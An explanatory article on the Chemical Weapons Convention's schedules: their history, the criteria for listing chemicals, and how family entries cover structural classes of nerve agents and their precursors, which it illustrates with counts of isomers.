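# The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and the listing of dual-use chemicals

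## What the Convention bans and what its schedules are for

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans its members from developing, making, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the sixty-fifth state deposited its ratification, according to *Chemical Weapons*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, counted 193 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) when they met in The Hague in November 2026. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, according to a brochure by DOSH Malaysia, the Malaysian government's occupational safety department.

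The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Convention. Much of its routine work is based on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, in an annex to the treaty. The schedules are much narrower than the ban, which covers any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon. They list the chemicals that governments must report to the OPCW and let its inspectors check. An unlisted chemical can therefore still be a chemical weapon, and factories can lawfully make some listed chemicals by the tonne.

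### Why the 1925 Geneva Protocol was not enough

The armies of the First World War got much of their poison gas from ordinary industry. They put what UNODA calls "well known commercial chemicals", including chlorine and phosgene, into standard grenades and artillery shells, and nearly 100,000 people died. Public outrage led governments to sign the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. The Protocol, which is still in force, prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but does not ban developing, producing or storing them.

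The promise was also weak in form. Zanders (2026) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which made the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war broke it, the other could retaliate in kind. A state had no obligations under it to an enemy that had not joined, or to a colony or insurgent group, which could not join. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they ratified the Protocol. A state could retaliate with gas only if it had a stockpile, which the Protocol allowed. UNODA estimates that by the 1970s and 1980s about 25 states were developing a chemical weapons capability.

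A ban on manufacture would have closed that gap, but diplomats knew before 1925 that such a ban would be difficult. Zanders recounts that the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder with gas than with guns and ammunition. Many of the gases had commercial uses. The League's military advisers added that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Viviani's difficulty is now called the dual-use problem, meaning that the same chemical or equipment can serve a civilian trade or a weapons programme.

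Negotiators began serious work on a full ban only decades later. Talks intensified after the United States submitted a draft in 1984, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran made them more urgent, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted the text on 3 September 1992, after twelve years of negotiation.

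Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (official text, OPCW) corrects both faults of the Protocol. It bans developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it forbids military preparations to use them and helping others do anything the treaty prohibits. Each state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do these things, so one state's breach does not release another. Most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the Convention. Article VII extends the ban to private persons by requiring each state to make the same acts crimes under its own law.

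### How Article II defines a chemical weapon

Everything in Article I depends on what counts as a chemical weapon. The OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains that a definition limited to what most people picture, a shell full of gas, would have covered only a small part of what the treaty had to prohibit. Such a definition would let a state keep the chemical in one depot and the empty shells in another and claim to own no chemical weapons. In a binary munition, two chemicals meet only around the time of firing, so neither need be lethal in storage.

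Article II therefore breaks the weapon into components and bans each of them, "together or separately": the toxic chemical or its precursors, any munition or device specifically designed to cause harm by releasing such a chemical, and any equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. The ban covers only hardware "specifically designed" for these purposes because states keep the right to own conventional shells and the guns that fire them.

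Chemicals needed a different approach, since those such as chlorine are not designed specifically for war. The drafters began with very wide definitions. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes. This includes poisons produced by plants or microbes as well as those made in factories. The definition does not cover harm to plants, so a herbicide is not a toxic chemical merely because an army sprays it on crops, although the treaty's preamble recognises a separate prohibition on herbicides as a method of warfare. A herbicide used to poison people or animals does fall under the definition.

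A precursor is any chemical reactant that takes part, at any stage and by whatever method, in producing a toxic chemical. This definition includes substances that may themselves be fairly harmless.

Taken alone, these two definitions would outlaw a good part of the chemical industry. The exception that follows them prevents this, and it has two conditions. The first concerns purpose. Toxic chemicals and precursors are chemical weapons except where their holder intends them for what the treaty calls "purposes not prohibited". Article II lists four groups of these permitted purposes:

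- peaceful purposes, such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, which includes work on masks, detectors and antidotes;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare (a missile fuel that happens to be poisonous would be an example);
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The treaty prohibits any purpose outside the four permitted groups, so a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a use that nobody thought of in 1992. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, its current public guide, points out that the treaty never states what "chemical weapons purposes" are.

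The second condition, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, is that the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Intention is hard to prove, and any government can say its stocks are for research, but outsiders can compare what a state holds with the use it claims. Sarin, a nerve agent, has virtually no peaceful use, but a defence laboratory may need a very small amount to test protective equipment. A government that gave the same explanation for holding tonnes of it would fail the condition on quantity. A fertiliser company could not justify holding any sarin, because it is the wrong type of chemical for the company's work.

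Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. It defines any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Because the rule names no substances, it also covers new ones that chemists make. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, concludes that the Convention bans all chemical weapons, present and future, including those unknown to the negotiators.

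### One drum of phosgene

Phosgene shows how the steps fit together. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plastics company might, for example, have a drum of it in its store.

Phosgene can kill through its action on the lungs, so it is a toxic chemical, and the phosgene in the drum is a chemical weapon unless the exception applies. The exception applies here because the company intends to make plastics, which is an industrial purpose that requires phosgene, and the plant will use up a drum in the ordinary course of business. The state where the plant stands needs no special permission, since Article VI gives every state party the right to produce and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

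If an army fills a shell with phosgene from the same drum, the phosgene becomes a chemical weapon, because its purpose is now to poison people in war, which the Convention does not permit. The shell is also a chemical weapon if it was designed to release gas.

A chemical can legally become a weapon well before anyone fills a shell with it. If the company's owner sets the drum aside for a militia, the phosgene is a chemical weapon while it still stands in the factory store, because the owner now intends it for a prohibited purpose. If the owner instead says the phosgene is all for plastics, but has a thousand drums and work for only ten, the stock no longer matches the stated use and the owner has to explain the excess. This case is the hardest in practice because real factories hold reserves and lose orders, and Article II gives no figure for how much is too much.

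Phosgene is on Schedule 3, but the reasoning did not depend on that. It would give the same results for chlorine, which is on no schedule. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives chlorine as its example of an unscheduled chemical of security concern, since it is very widely used in industry and has recently been used as a weapon, including in Syria.

### Why so broad a ban needs lists

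A government can use the general-purpose criterion to judge any chemical, but inspectors also need a basis for choosing which plants to visit. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are used throughout modern industry, and no inspectorate could track all of them from factory to customer. Inspectors also cannot tell from a warehouse visit what the owner intends.

Article VI gives each state two duties. The state must take the necessary measures to ensure that all toxic chemicals and precursors on its territory serve only permitted purposes. It must also submit a much smaller group to verification through declarations and inspections. That group consists of the chemicals on the three schedules, the facilities connected with them, and certain other plants, chiefly large producers of unscheduled organic chemicals.

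The schedules also protect the companies being inspected by letting them know in advance what to report. Article VIII requires the OPCW to inspect in the least intrusive way that is still effective, ask only for the data it needs and keep business information confidential. Article VI adds that states must apply the system without hampering economic or technological development.

The drafters made clear that the schedules identify chemicals for verification measures and do not set the limits of the ban. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the part of the treaty that contains the schedules, states just before the first list that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." The definitions of toxic chemical and precursor in Article II each carry a note to the same effect.

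The schedules also have some legal force beyond monitoring. States may produce, hold and transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only under special restrictions, so the treaty limits these activities as well as monitoring them. Article II also defines a riot control agent, such as tear gas, partly as a chemical not listed in any schedule. If states parties added a tear gas to a schedule, it would no longer count as a riot control agent under the treaty.

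In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, former OPCW policy officer Kelle argues that any list is a limited tool for implementing a generic prohibition. The schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020, although published accounts had long claimed that Soviet scientists had worked on a further group of nerve agents, the Novichoks. The Convention banned these agents as weapons throughout, but the declarations and inspections that come with listing did not apply to them until 2020. Kelle recommends that states parties reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion, which suggests that he does not think they can take its meaning for granted.

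National governments bear much of the responsibility for controlling unscheduled chemicals. The OPCW mentions export controls, reporting rules and codes of practice as measures a state might take to keep vulnerable chemicals from people who might misuse them. By July 2022, according to DOSH Malaysia, 118 states had laws covering all the initial measures the Convention requires, and another 40 had laws covering only some of them.

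### The three schedules and the OPCW

The Annex sorts chemicals by the danger they pose to the treaty and by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 holds known chemical weapons such as sarin, their close relatives and their immediate precursors, which have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some industrial use, though not on a large commercial scale, such as thiodiglycol, which textile dyers use. Schedule 3 holds chemicals, such as phosgene, that could serve as weapons or help to make them but that industry may produce in large quantities. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, as the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes.

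Three organs run the system. The principal one is the Conference of the States Parties, which meets yearly and in which every member has a vote. It decides matters of substance by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The Conference elects the Executive Council, made up of 41 states that serve two-year terms, with seats divided by region and partly by the size of national chemical industries. The Council supervises the running of the treaty and considers suspected breaches. The Technical Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises the Director-General, who since July 2026 has been Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of funds* (2026) reports that she told the Conference in November that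 members had not paid about 20 million euros, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, and that the Secretariat's divisions were to pause operational activities from 1 December.

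## The criteria for Schedules 1, 2 and 3

The Annex on Chemicals begins with guidelines for deciding which schedule, if any, should include a given chemical. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, gives three grounds: how toxic the chemical is, its history of use in chemical warfare, and its commercial usefulness. The guidelines also include a fourth ground, the chemical's role in making other listed chemicals. This ground matters because 28 of the 47 entries in OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an illustrated guide for diplomats, are for precursors.

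### The guidelines side by side

The guidelines for Schedule 2 apply to toxic chemicals that are not on Schedule 1, and to precursors. The guidelines for Schedule 3 apply only to chemicals on neither of the other schedules. A state assessing a new chemical therefore considers the strictest schedule first. The table compares the criteria, with the treaty's words in quotation marks.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
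|---|---|---|---|
| Past as a weapon | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon | No criterion | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon |
| Risk to the treaty's "object and purpose" | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "a risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would" enable use as a weapon | "could" enable use as a weapon | "might" enable use as a weapon |
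| Similar structure | Close relative of a toxic chemical on Schedule 1, with comparable properties known or expected | No criterion | No criterion |
| Place in the production chain | Precursor in the "final single technological stage" of making a toxic chemical on Schedule 1 | Precursor in a reaction at the final stage of forming a chemical on Schedule 1 or in part A of Schedule 2, or otherwise important in making one | Important in making a chemical on Schedule 1 or in part B of Schedule 2 |
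| Legitimate use | "little or no use" | Not produced in large commercial quantities | "may be produced in large commercial quantities" |

The criterion of past use is broader for Schedule 1 than for Schedule 3 because it includes development. A chemical can therefore meet it even if the state that developed it as a weapon never built a stockpile. Schedule 2 has no such criterion, so a chemical can be listed there even if it has no military history.

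The guidelines give no figures for the three levels of risk. For Schedule 1, a chemical with no history as a weapon poses a high risk if it has a "high potential" for prohibited use and meets at least one of three conditions: a structure similar to a listed agent's, sufficient toxicity, or a role in the last stage of production. For Schedules 2 and 3, the risk comes from either the chemical's toxicity or its importance in making other chemicals.

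The toxicity criterion is worded almost the same way for all three schedules. It refers to "lethal or incapacitating toxicity as well as other properties", so it covers chemicals that disable people as well as those that kill them. Toxicity alone is not enough, since a highly toxic chemical that nobody could store or spread would make a poor weapon. Only the verb changes, from "would" in Schedule 1 to "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3, which expresses falling confidence that the chemical would work as a weapon.

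Precursors are scheduled partly by how close they are to the finished weapon. Schedule 1 covers precursors used in the final stage of production, "regardless of whether this stage takes place in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere", which includes those that react inside binary weapons. Schedule 3 reaches furthest back in the production process, because a chemical can qualify by helping to make a Schedule 2 precursor. A summary chart in the OPCW's illustrated guide compares the three schedules by the number of reaction steps to a weapon and by the quantity that industry makes for peaceful purposes. Both increase from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3.

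The Schedule 1 criterion on legitimate use concerns whether a chemical has any real use, while those for Schedules 2 and 3 concern how much of it industry makes. A chemical can be valuable to a few laboratories without being produced in large commercial quantities. The word "may" in the Schedule 3 criterion means that large-scale production is not required, so states can list a chemical there even if few companies make it.

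### Why the criteria are not a checklist

Under the guidelines published by the OPCW, the criteria "shall be taken into account" when considering whether to list a chemical. States must therefore consider all of them, but the guidelines do not specify how many a chemical must meet or how much weight each carries. The only exception is within the Schedule 1 criterion on high risk, which a chemical satisfies by meeting "one or more" of its three conditions.

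The drafting history supports this reading. Bernauer (1990), *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reprints the draft annex of August 1989, in which the guidelines for Schedule 1 "should" be taken into account, "singly or in combination". The final text has the firmer "shall" and omits "singly or in combination". The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), in which the chairman of the negotiating committee explained his compromise draft, says that wherever the draft joined the items of a list with "or", each item was sufficient by itself. The main criteria for each schedule have neither "or" nor "and" between them.

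A strict test would also have given odd results. If a chemical had to meet every criterion, a new nerve agent with no history as a weapon could not go on Schedule 1. If one criterion were enough, Schedule 1 would have to include a great many obscure laboratory compounds, because most of them have "little or no use". It would also have to include phosgene, because armies have used it as a weapon.

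In practice, toxicity, past use as a weapon and a role in weapons production are reasons to list a chemical. The extent of its legitimate use helps to decide how strict a schedule it should go on, but is a poor reason for listing it.

Because the guidelines are flexible, two governments can apply them in good faith and reach different conclusions, and nothing in the text shows which of them is wrong.

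### From lethality to risk and civilian use

Negotiators in the 1980s began with a seemingly more objective scale based on median lethal dose, the amount of a chemical that kills half of a group of test animals. Their working draft, known as the rolling text, used this measure to divide toxic chemicals into "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" ones. According to Bernauer, the boundaries between these categories had appeared in an earlier joint US-Soviet paper. Published toxicity figures came from laboratories using different methods, so in 1982 the delegations unanimously adopted standard test procedures.

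The scale was hard to apply even to well-known weapons. According to a note in the 1989 draft, the figures might need slight changes to put sulfur mustard, the blister agent of the First World War, in the top class. Delegations also disagreed about the bottom class. One proposal defined it by dose, and another by effect, with an optional phrase to cover chemicals that normally incapacitate people temporarily without killing them. Lethality was an even poorer guide to classifying precursors, because some are not very poisonous themselves.

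Sweden proposed a different approach in 1985. The proposal sorted chemicals into three groups according to how far states had used them, or might use them, as weapons, and gave each group its own rules on declaration and verification. The negotiating committee discussed it in 1986 and built its basic approach into the draft. Toxicity remained important, but as part of a broader idea of risk, which Bernauer explains combined a chemical's hazard with the purpose it could serve. Negotiators also considered how a listing would affect peaceful activities.

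Commercial use became a criterion largely for practical reasons. Several countries gave the conference data on their industries' output of Schedule 2 chemicals, and the figures showed that civilian companies made and used considerable quantities of some of the most important precursors. Bernauer concluded that states could hardly restrict these precursors in the same way as nerve agents. There were also probably too many plants to monitor in the same way. One proposal would have allowed minimal or no peaceful use of key precursors. Bernauer warned that its consequences were hard to assess and that it might restrict the chemical industry unnecessarily.

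By the end of 1989 he could summarise the emerging system using two scales, risk and civil use. Schedule 1 combined very high risk with little or no civil use, and Schedule 3 combined moderate risk with large or very large civil use. Risk usually falls as civil use rises, but neither causes the other. Phosgene's use in making plastics does not make it less poisonous, but its large market affects how much control governments and companies will accept and how much an inspectorate can carry out.

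The 1989 guidelines still emphasized lethality, and the first five for Schedule 1 each began with "Super-toxic lethal chemicals". The final version has no such classes, and toxicity is one consideration among several. In June 1992 the chairman reported that he had streamlined the guidelines and divided each schedule into parts A and B. He said that "years of tough negotiations" had produced no complete agreement on which chemicals belonged where, so he settled the remaining disputes himself with compromises. Some placements therefore reflect bargaining as well as the criteria.

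### How the criteria apply to particular chemicals

Sarin is the simplest case because every criterion that applies to it favours Schedule 1. States produced and stockpiled it as a weapon, it is lethal, and it has almost no peaceful use. Its closest precursors have no commercial value either. The OPCW's illustrated guide lists what industry makes from each scheduled precursor, and it gives "Nothing" for all four precursor entries on Schedule 1.

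The criteria conflict for phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. Both were used as weapons in the First World War and are highly toxic, which alone would favour Schedule 1. But industry uses phosgene to make foams, coatings, plastics and medicines, and hydrogen cyanide to make plastics and synthetic fibres. Schedule 1 would have put these industries under rules written for nerve agents. Negotiators put both chemicals on Schedule 3, so extensive legitimate use outweighed toxicity and wartime use combined. Chlorine has a similar wartime record but is on no schedule because its civilian trade is so large.

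Thiodiglycol, a precursor, raises the same conflict. Bernauer notes that it is one stage away from mustard gas, a Schedule 1 chemical, so it appears to satisfy the Schedule 1 criterion on precursors. But manufacturers use it in water-based inks, dyes and plastics, so it does not fit the description of a chemical with little or no legitimate use. The 1989 draft records a view that it belonged on Schedule 3. Negotiators left it on Schedule 2, where it receives more scrutiny than it would on Schedule 3 but its manufacturers avoid the restrictions of Schedule 1.

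Nitrogen mustards are blister agents, but doctors have used nitrogen mustard to treat cancer. Their toxicity and military history favour listing them in Schedule 1. The medical use counts against this, but it requires only small amounts, and Schedule 1 allows for chemicals with "little or no use" for purposes the Convention permits.

Negotiators kept the nitrogen mustards on Schedule 1 and adjusted the production rules to allow for their medical use. The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to confine all production of Schedule 1 chemicals to one small facility in each country. The United States objected that this would interfere too much with civilian industry, especially pharmaceutical companies. Discussion of an exception began with nitrogen mustard because of its medical value, and around 1987 and 1988 the Soviet side accepted that other facilities could make it. Delegations then discussed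 limited production of other Schedule 1 chemicals.

Delegations also disagreed about where to list the precursors of the nitrogen mustards. Some wanted them off Schedule 3, while others thought that two of them belonged on the stricter Schedule 2 because of the risk and the quantities produced. According to the Conference on Disarmament, the chairman left them on Schedule 3 as a compromise. He asked delegations to judge this together with another concession, which exempted companies that only consume Schedule 3 chemicals from declaring them. The criteria alone could not have settled the disagreement, since both sides could appeal to them. According to the guide for diplomats, another precursor in this group is used in personal care and automotive products.

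BZ's place in Schedule 2 is harder to explain from the text. BZ acts on the central nervous system and is an incapacitant, a chemical meant to disable people without killing them. The United States produced it as a weapon during the Cold War, so it meets the criterion of past use, and the final guidelines cover incapacitating as well as lethal toxicity. It also has little civilian use. These points favour Schedule 1, where the 1989 draft still listed it. The 1992 note records that most support was for Schedule 2 but gives no reasons.

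Negotiators compensated for BZ's lower placement, on Schedule 2, by subjecting it to closer monitoring than the other chemicals there. In the treaty and in OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an asterisk marks BZ for special thresholds. The chairman explained that the asterisk reflected the particular risk BZ posed, and that its thresholds for declaration and verification were much lower than those for other chemicals on the list.

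PFIB (perfluoroisobutene) is listed because it is toxic. It is a gas that forms as an unwanted by-product of making fluoropolymers, plastics that include non-stick coatings. The criterion on commercial production is difficult to apply to it, because factories can generate a lot of PFIB without intending to make or sell any. Bernauer reports that the United Kingdom used PFIB to illustrate this difficulty. PFIB fits Schedule 2 well if the criterion counts only what companies make for a legitimate purpose, but less well if it counts everything a plant generates. The 1989 draft mentioned PFIB only in a footnote, as a suggestion for part of Schedule 2, and the final treaty lists it there. Schedule 2 has no criterion of past use, so listing PFIB did not require evidence that an army had stockpiled it.

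Ricin, which comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin, which comes from algae, were placed in Schedule 1 after a dispute about whether the treaty should cover them. The Soviet Union and its allies argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already banned toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Other delegations pointed out that the 1972 treaty had no international verification. The Soviet Union changed its position in the second half of 1989 and agreed to cover the most dangerous toxins. The extreme toxicity of ricin and saxitoxin supported placing them in Schedule 1, the strictest list. Their military history was a weaker argument, since some Western countries had proposed them for a list of super-toxic chemicals that nobody had yet turned into weapons.

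Some delegations saw ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins on Schedule 1, as "markers", meaning examples that would show that the treaty covered toxins generally. A late draft also listed botulinum toxin on Schedule 2. Some delegations wanted to keep it there because the 1972 treaty provided no inspections, but the chairman removed it because most delegations thought the two markers were enough. Negotiators chose a small sample of toxins to establish a principle, not to rank poisons by danger, so botulinum toxin's omission does not reflect how dangerous it is.

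### Past arsenals and future risk

One objection to the criteria is that they fit past weapons better than future ones. The original Schedule 1 partly supports this, because six of its eight entries for toxic chemicals cover nerve and blister agents that states had made for their arsenals. During the negotiations, the Netherlands observed that the draft Schedule 1 contained only super-toxic chemicals that states had already used for weapons, and argued that others deserved attention too. Under the draft, a plant making an unlisted chemical of similar toxicity could go undeclared, even though it might have the safety systems and equipment to switch to a listed one.

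For several years the draft contained a remedy, a fourth schedule for super-toxic chemicals that had no weapons use at the time but might acquire one. Delegations proposed it in 1985 and added it to the rolling text in 1987. Chemical manufacturers in most Western countries opposed it. Companies, especially pharmaceutical ones, handled small amounts of such chemicals in sensitive research laboratories and feared that inspectors would expose commercial secrets. Critics also doubted that anyone could complete the list, because there were perhaps thousands of candidates and nobody had precisely measured the toxicity of many of them.

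Italy objected to the principle itself, arguing that toxicity and production capacity are only weakly connected with actual use as a weapon. It thought states should treat a toxic chemical as a potential weapon only if reliable evidence showed that someone had used it experimentally in suspicious activities. East Germany instead suggested an open list of potentially risky chemicals, with occasional checks on the plants that made them. In 1989 negotiators dropped the fourth schedule and moved its subject matter into a part of Schedule 2. By the end of the year, the only chemical they had put there was one the United States had proposed, amiton, a relative of the nerve agent VX.

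The best reply to the objection is clause 1(b) of the final guidelines. In the OPCW text, it covers a chemical that "poses otherwise a high risk", and the word "otherwise" separates it from the clause on past use. A state can rely on 1(b) without showing that anyone has made the chemical into a weapon, and without the evidence of suspicious experiments that Italy wanted. This clause requires only that the chemical has a high potential for prohibited use and meets at least one of three conditions: it closely resembles a listed agent, it has the necessary toxicity and other properties, or it is a precursor in the last stage of production. Schedule 2 also allows for future risk, as its inclusion of amiton and PFIB shows.

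This answers the objection as far as the text goes, but less fully in practice. The condition on similar structure covers chemicals that resemble those already on Schedule 1, so it is of little help with an entirely new type of agent. The condition on toxicity has no such limit, but it can be applied only if someone knows the new chemical's properties and is willing to present them to other governments, and a state with a secret programme has every reason not to. The criteria permit listing before a chemical has a history as a weapon, but they do not oblige any state to propose it. Clause 1(b) was available from the day the treaty came into force, yet the schedules stayed the same for 23 years, and states did not accept every group of chemicals that Russia proposed in 2019.

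## How entries define families of molecules, and what falls outside them

States parties can list a chemical in a schedule by naming it or by describing a structure it shares with a family of molecules. A single name is clear, but it does not cover the molecule's close relatives. A family entry covers every molecule with the described structure, including those that no chemist has yet made.

The Annex uses both methods. Sorted by their wording, its 47 entries divide as follows.

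| | Families | Short lists of named relatives | Single chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Schedule 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The middle column contains three closed lists that look like families: nine sulfur mustards, three lewisites (blister agents that contain arsenic) and three nitrogen mustards. The 2019 amendment added three of the eight families on Schedule 1 and, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), one individual chemical.

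### How to read a family entry

The first entry on Schedule 1, 1.A.01, covers sarin and its relatives. Its wording in the OPCW text is easiest to read from the end: "O-Alkyl (<=C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates".

The last word of the entry names the core that every member of the family shares: a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom and an oxygen atom, with two more positions to fill. Each position holds an alkyl group, which consists only of carbon and hydrogen, with single bonds between the carbon atoms. These carbon atoms may form a straight chain, a branched chain or a ring.

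The rest of the entry limits the two groups. The "O-Alkyl" group joins the phosphorus through an oxygen atom and may have up to ten carbon atoms, with rings allowed. The other group bonds directly to the phosphorus and must be methyl (one carbon), ethyl (two), or either of the two forms of propyl (three).

Any molecule with this core and a permitted group in each position is on Schedule 1, whether or not it has been shown to be poisonous. Sarin has a propyl group in the first position and a methyl group in the second. Soman, another nerve agent, differs only in having a six-carbon group in the first position. The entry names both only as examples. United States regulations make this explicit. In the copy published by CustomsMobile, the entry begins with "Family" and introduces sarin and soman with "Not limited to the following examples".

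Some entries allow two variable groups on the same atom. Under a note in the Annex, every combination of the permitted groups then counts as listed unless the entry exempts it. Britain copied this rule into its Chemical Weapons Act, in *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors* (2003).

Entry 2.B.11, a family of precursors on Schedule 2, is a small example of the rule. Each member has two groups chosen from the same four. There are four ways to use the same group twice and six ways to use two different ones, so the description fits ten molecules. The entry exempts two of them by name, together with their salts. An exemption removes only the chemicals it names, so the other eight stay on the list.

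### The size of the sarin family

Counting the members of 1.A.01 means counting the alkyl groups with one to ten carbons. Mathematicians treat each group as a tree whose root is the carbon at the point of attachment. Each carbon forms four bonds, and one of them links it back toward the rest of the molecule, so it can have at most three branches.

The count for each size follows from the counts for smaller sizes. A four-carbon group has one carbon at the root and three more to distribute among the branches. If all three go into one branch, there are two possibilities, because a three-carbon group has two forms. Splitting them between two branches gives one more possibility, and putting one in each of three branches gives another, for a total of four.

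OEIS's *Number of rooted ternary trees with n nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the counts for larger groups. The numbers of possible groups with one to ten carbons are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 39, 89, 211 and 507, for a total of 879. Each of these groups can occur with any of the four groups permitted on the phosphorus, so the family has 4 × 879 = 3,516 members.

This figure leaves out groups that contain rings, which the entry also covers. It also counts molecules as one if they have the same atoms and bonds but differ in their arrangement in space, as a left hand differs from a right. OEIS's *Number of n-node steric rooted ternary trees* counts these forms separately, which raises the number of groups from 879 to 2,425. The phosphorus atom in this family can also have either of two arrangements, which doubles the number of molecules. The total is then 2 ×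 4 × 2,425 = 19,400, still without rings.

Such counts are easy to get wrong. The mathematician Arthur Cayley published an incorrect figure for the six-carbon groups in 1874, according to OEIS. OPCW officials helped write *Nomenclature, Chemical Abstracts Service Numbers, Isomer Enumeration, Ring Strain and Stereochemistry*, a 2020 article explaining the chemistry of the schedules to teachers and policymakers. Rücker, Meringer and Wassermann (2021), in their *Comment on "Nomenclature, Chemical Abstracts Service Numbers"*, used structure-generating software to correct some of its counts of related molecules. Timperley and Forman (2021), in their *Reply*, proposed updating the article with the corrected figures. The errors did not affect any chemical's legal status, because an entry applies to everything that fits its description.

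The same method works for the families of two other nerve agents, tabun and VX. The tabun entry combines 879 groups in one position with ten pairs in another, which gives 8,790 molecules. The VX entry also allows a hydrogen atom in place of the large group, which makes 880 options in that position. Combining these with ten pairs and four groups on the phosphorus gives 35,200 molecules. The sarin, tabun and VX entries together cover 47,506 molecules, not counting rings, mirror-image forms and salts.

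States parties have declared far fewer chemicals. The OPCW's Handbook on Chemicals, a reference work for people who prepare declarations, contains every scheduled chemical that governments declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* gives the total for all three schedules as 2,236, including 84 chemicals that came under Schedule 1 through the recent additions. The sarin family alone contains more chemicals than that. The OPCW's online database contains 35,942 scheduled chemicals, still fewer than the three nerve-agent families combined.

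Chemists have made more scheduled chemicals than the 2,236 declared, since a declaration covers only what a government reports. Even so, most members of the large families have never been declared, and many may never have been made. States cannot have listed them on evidence about each one, so they relied on structure as a guide to effect, as the Schedule 1 guidelines allow.

### The catch-all entry, 2.B.04

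The broadest entry in the Annex is 2.B.04, one of the precursor entries on Schedule 2. It covers any chemical, other than those on Schedule 1, with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group "but not further carbon atoms". The phosphorus atom's other bonds can be to any atoms except carbon, and those atoms can be bonded to anything.

Unlike 1.A.01, this entry sets no carbon limit for the rest of the molecule and requires no fixed core beyond the phosphorus and its one small group, so in principle an unlimited number of molecules fit it. The drafters chose the bond between phosphorus and a small carbon group as a marker because sarin, soman and VX all contain it. A plant that makes other chemicals with this bond already works with part of the structure of these nerve agents.

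The bond also occurs in ordinary products. The OPCW gives flame retardants as the civilian use for this entry. The entry exempts only one chemical, the insecticide fonofos, which would otherwise be a Schedule 2 precursor because its phosphorus is bonded to an ethyl group and to no other carbon.

The words "except for those listed in Schedule 1" settle the overlap between the two lists. Sarin fits the description in 2.B.04, but the stricter schedule takes priority. A molecule that resembles sarin but has too many carbons in its larger group to qualify for 1.A.01 still has the marker bond, so it falls under 2.B.04 and remains controlled, though less strictly. This catch-all covers only families built around the same bond, and several other families have no equivalent entry.

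### How a molecule can fall outside an entry

A carbon limit is the easiest boundary to see but the hardest to justify chemically, because nothing in particular changes between a group with ten carbons and one with eleven. At this size, almost every added carbon more than doubles the number of groups, so 507 of the 879 groups in the sarin family have exactly ten. Raising the limit to eleven would add another 1,238 groups and increase the family from 3,516 members to 8,468. Any limit will exclude more molecules than it includes, but without one the entry would cover an unlimited number.

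A difference in the core matters more than exceeding a carbon limit, because states can simply adjust the limit but must know that a new core exists before they can cover it. A family entry allows variation only in the positions it marks as variable, so a molecule that differs in one fixed feature is not a member, however similar its effects. The Novichok agents stayed off the schedules until 2020 for this reason. Even after states had added broad families to cover them, the OPCW reported an unscheduled nerve agent in samples from the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle notes that this agent combined features of several of the new entries.

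The short lists of named relatives have a similar weakness. The entry for sulfur mustards has no general formula, so it covers only the nine chemicals it names.

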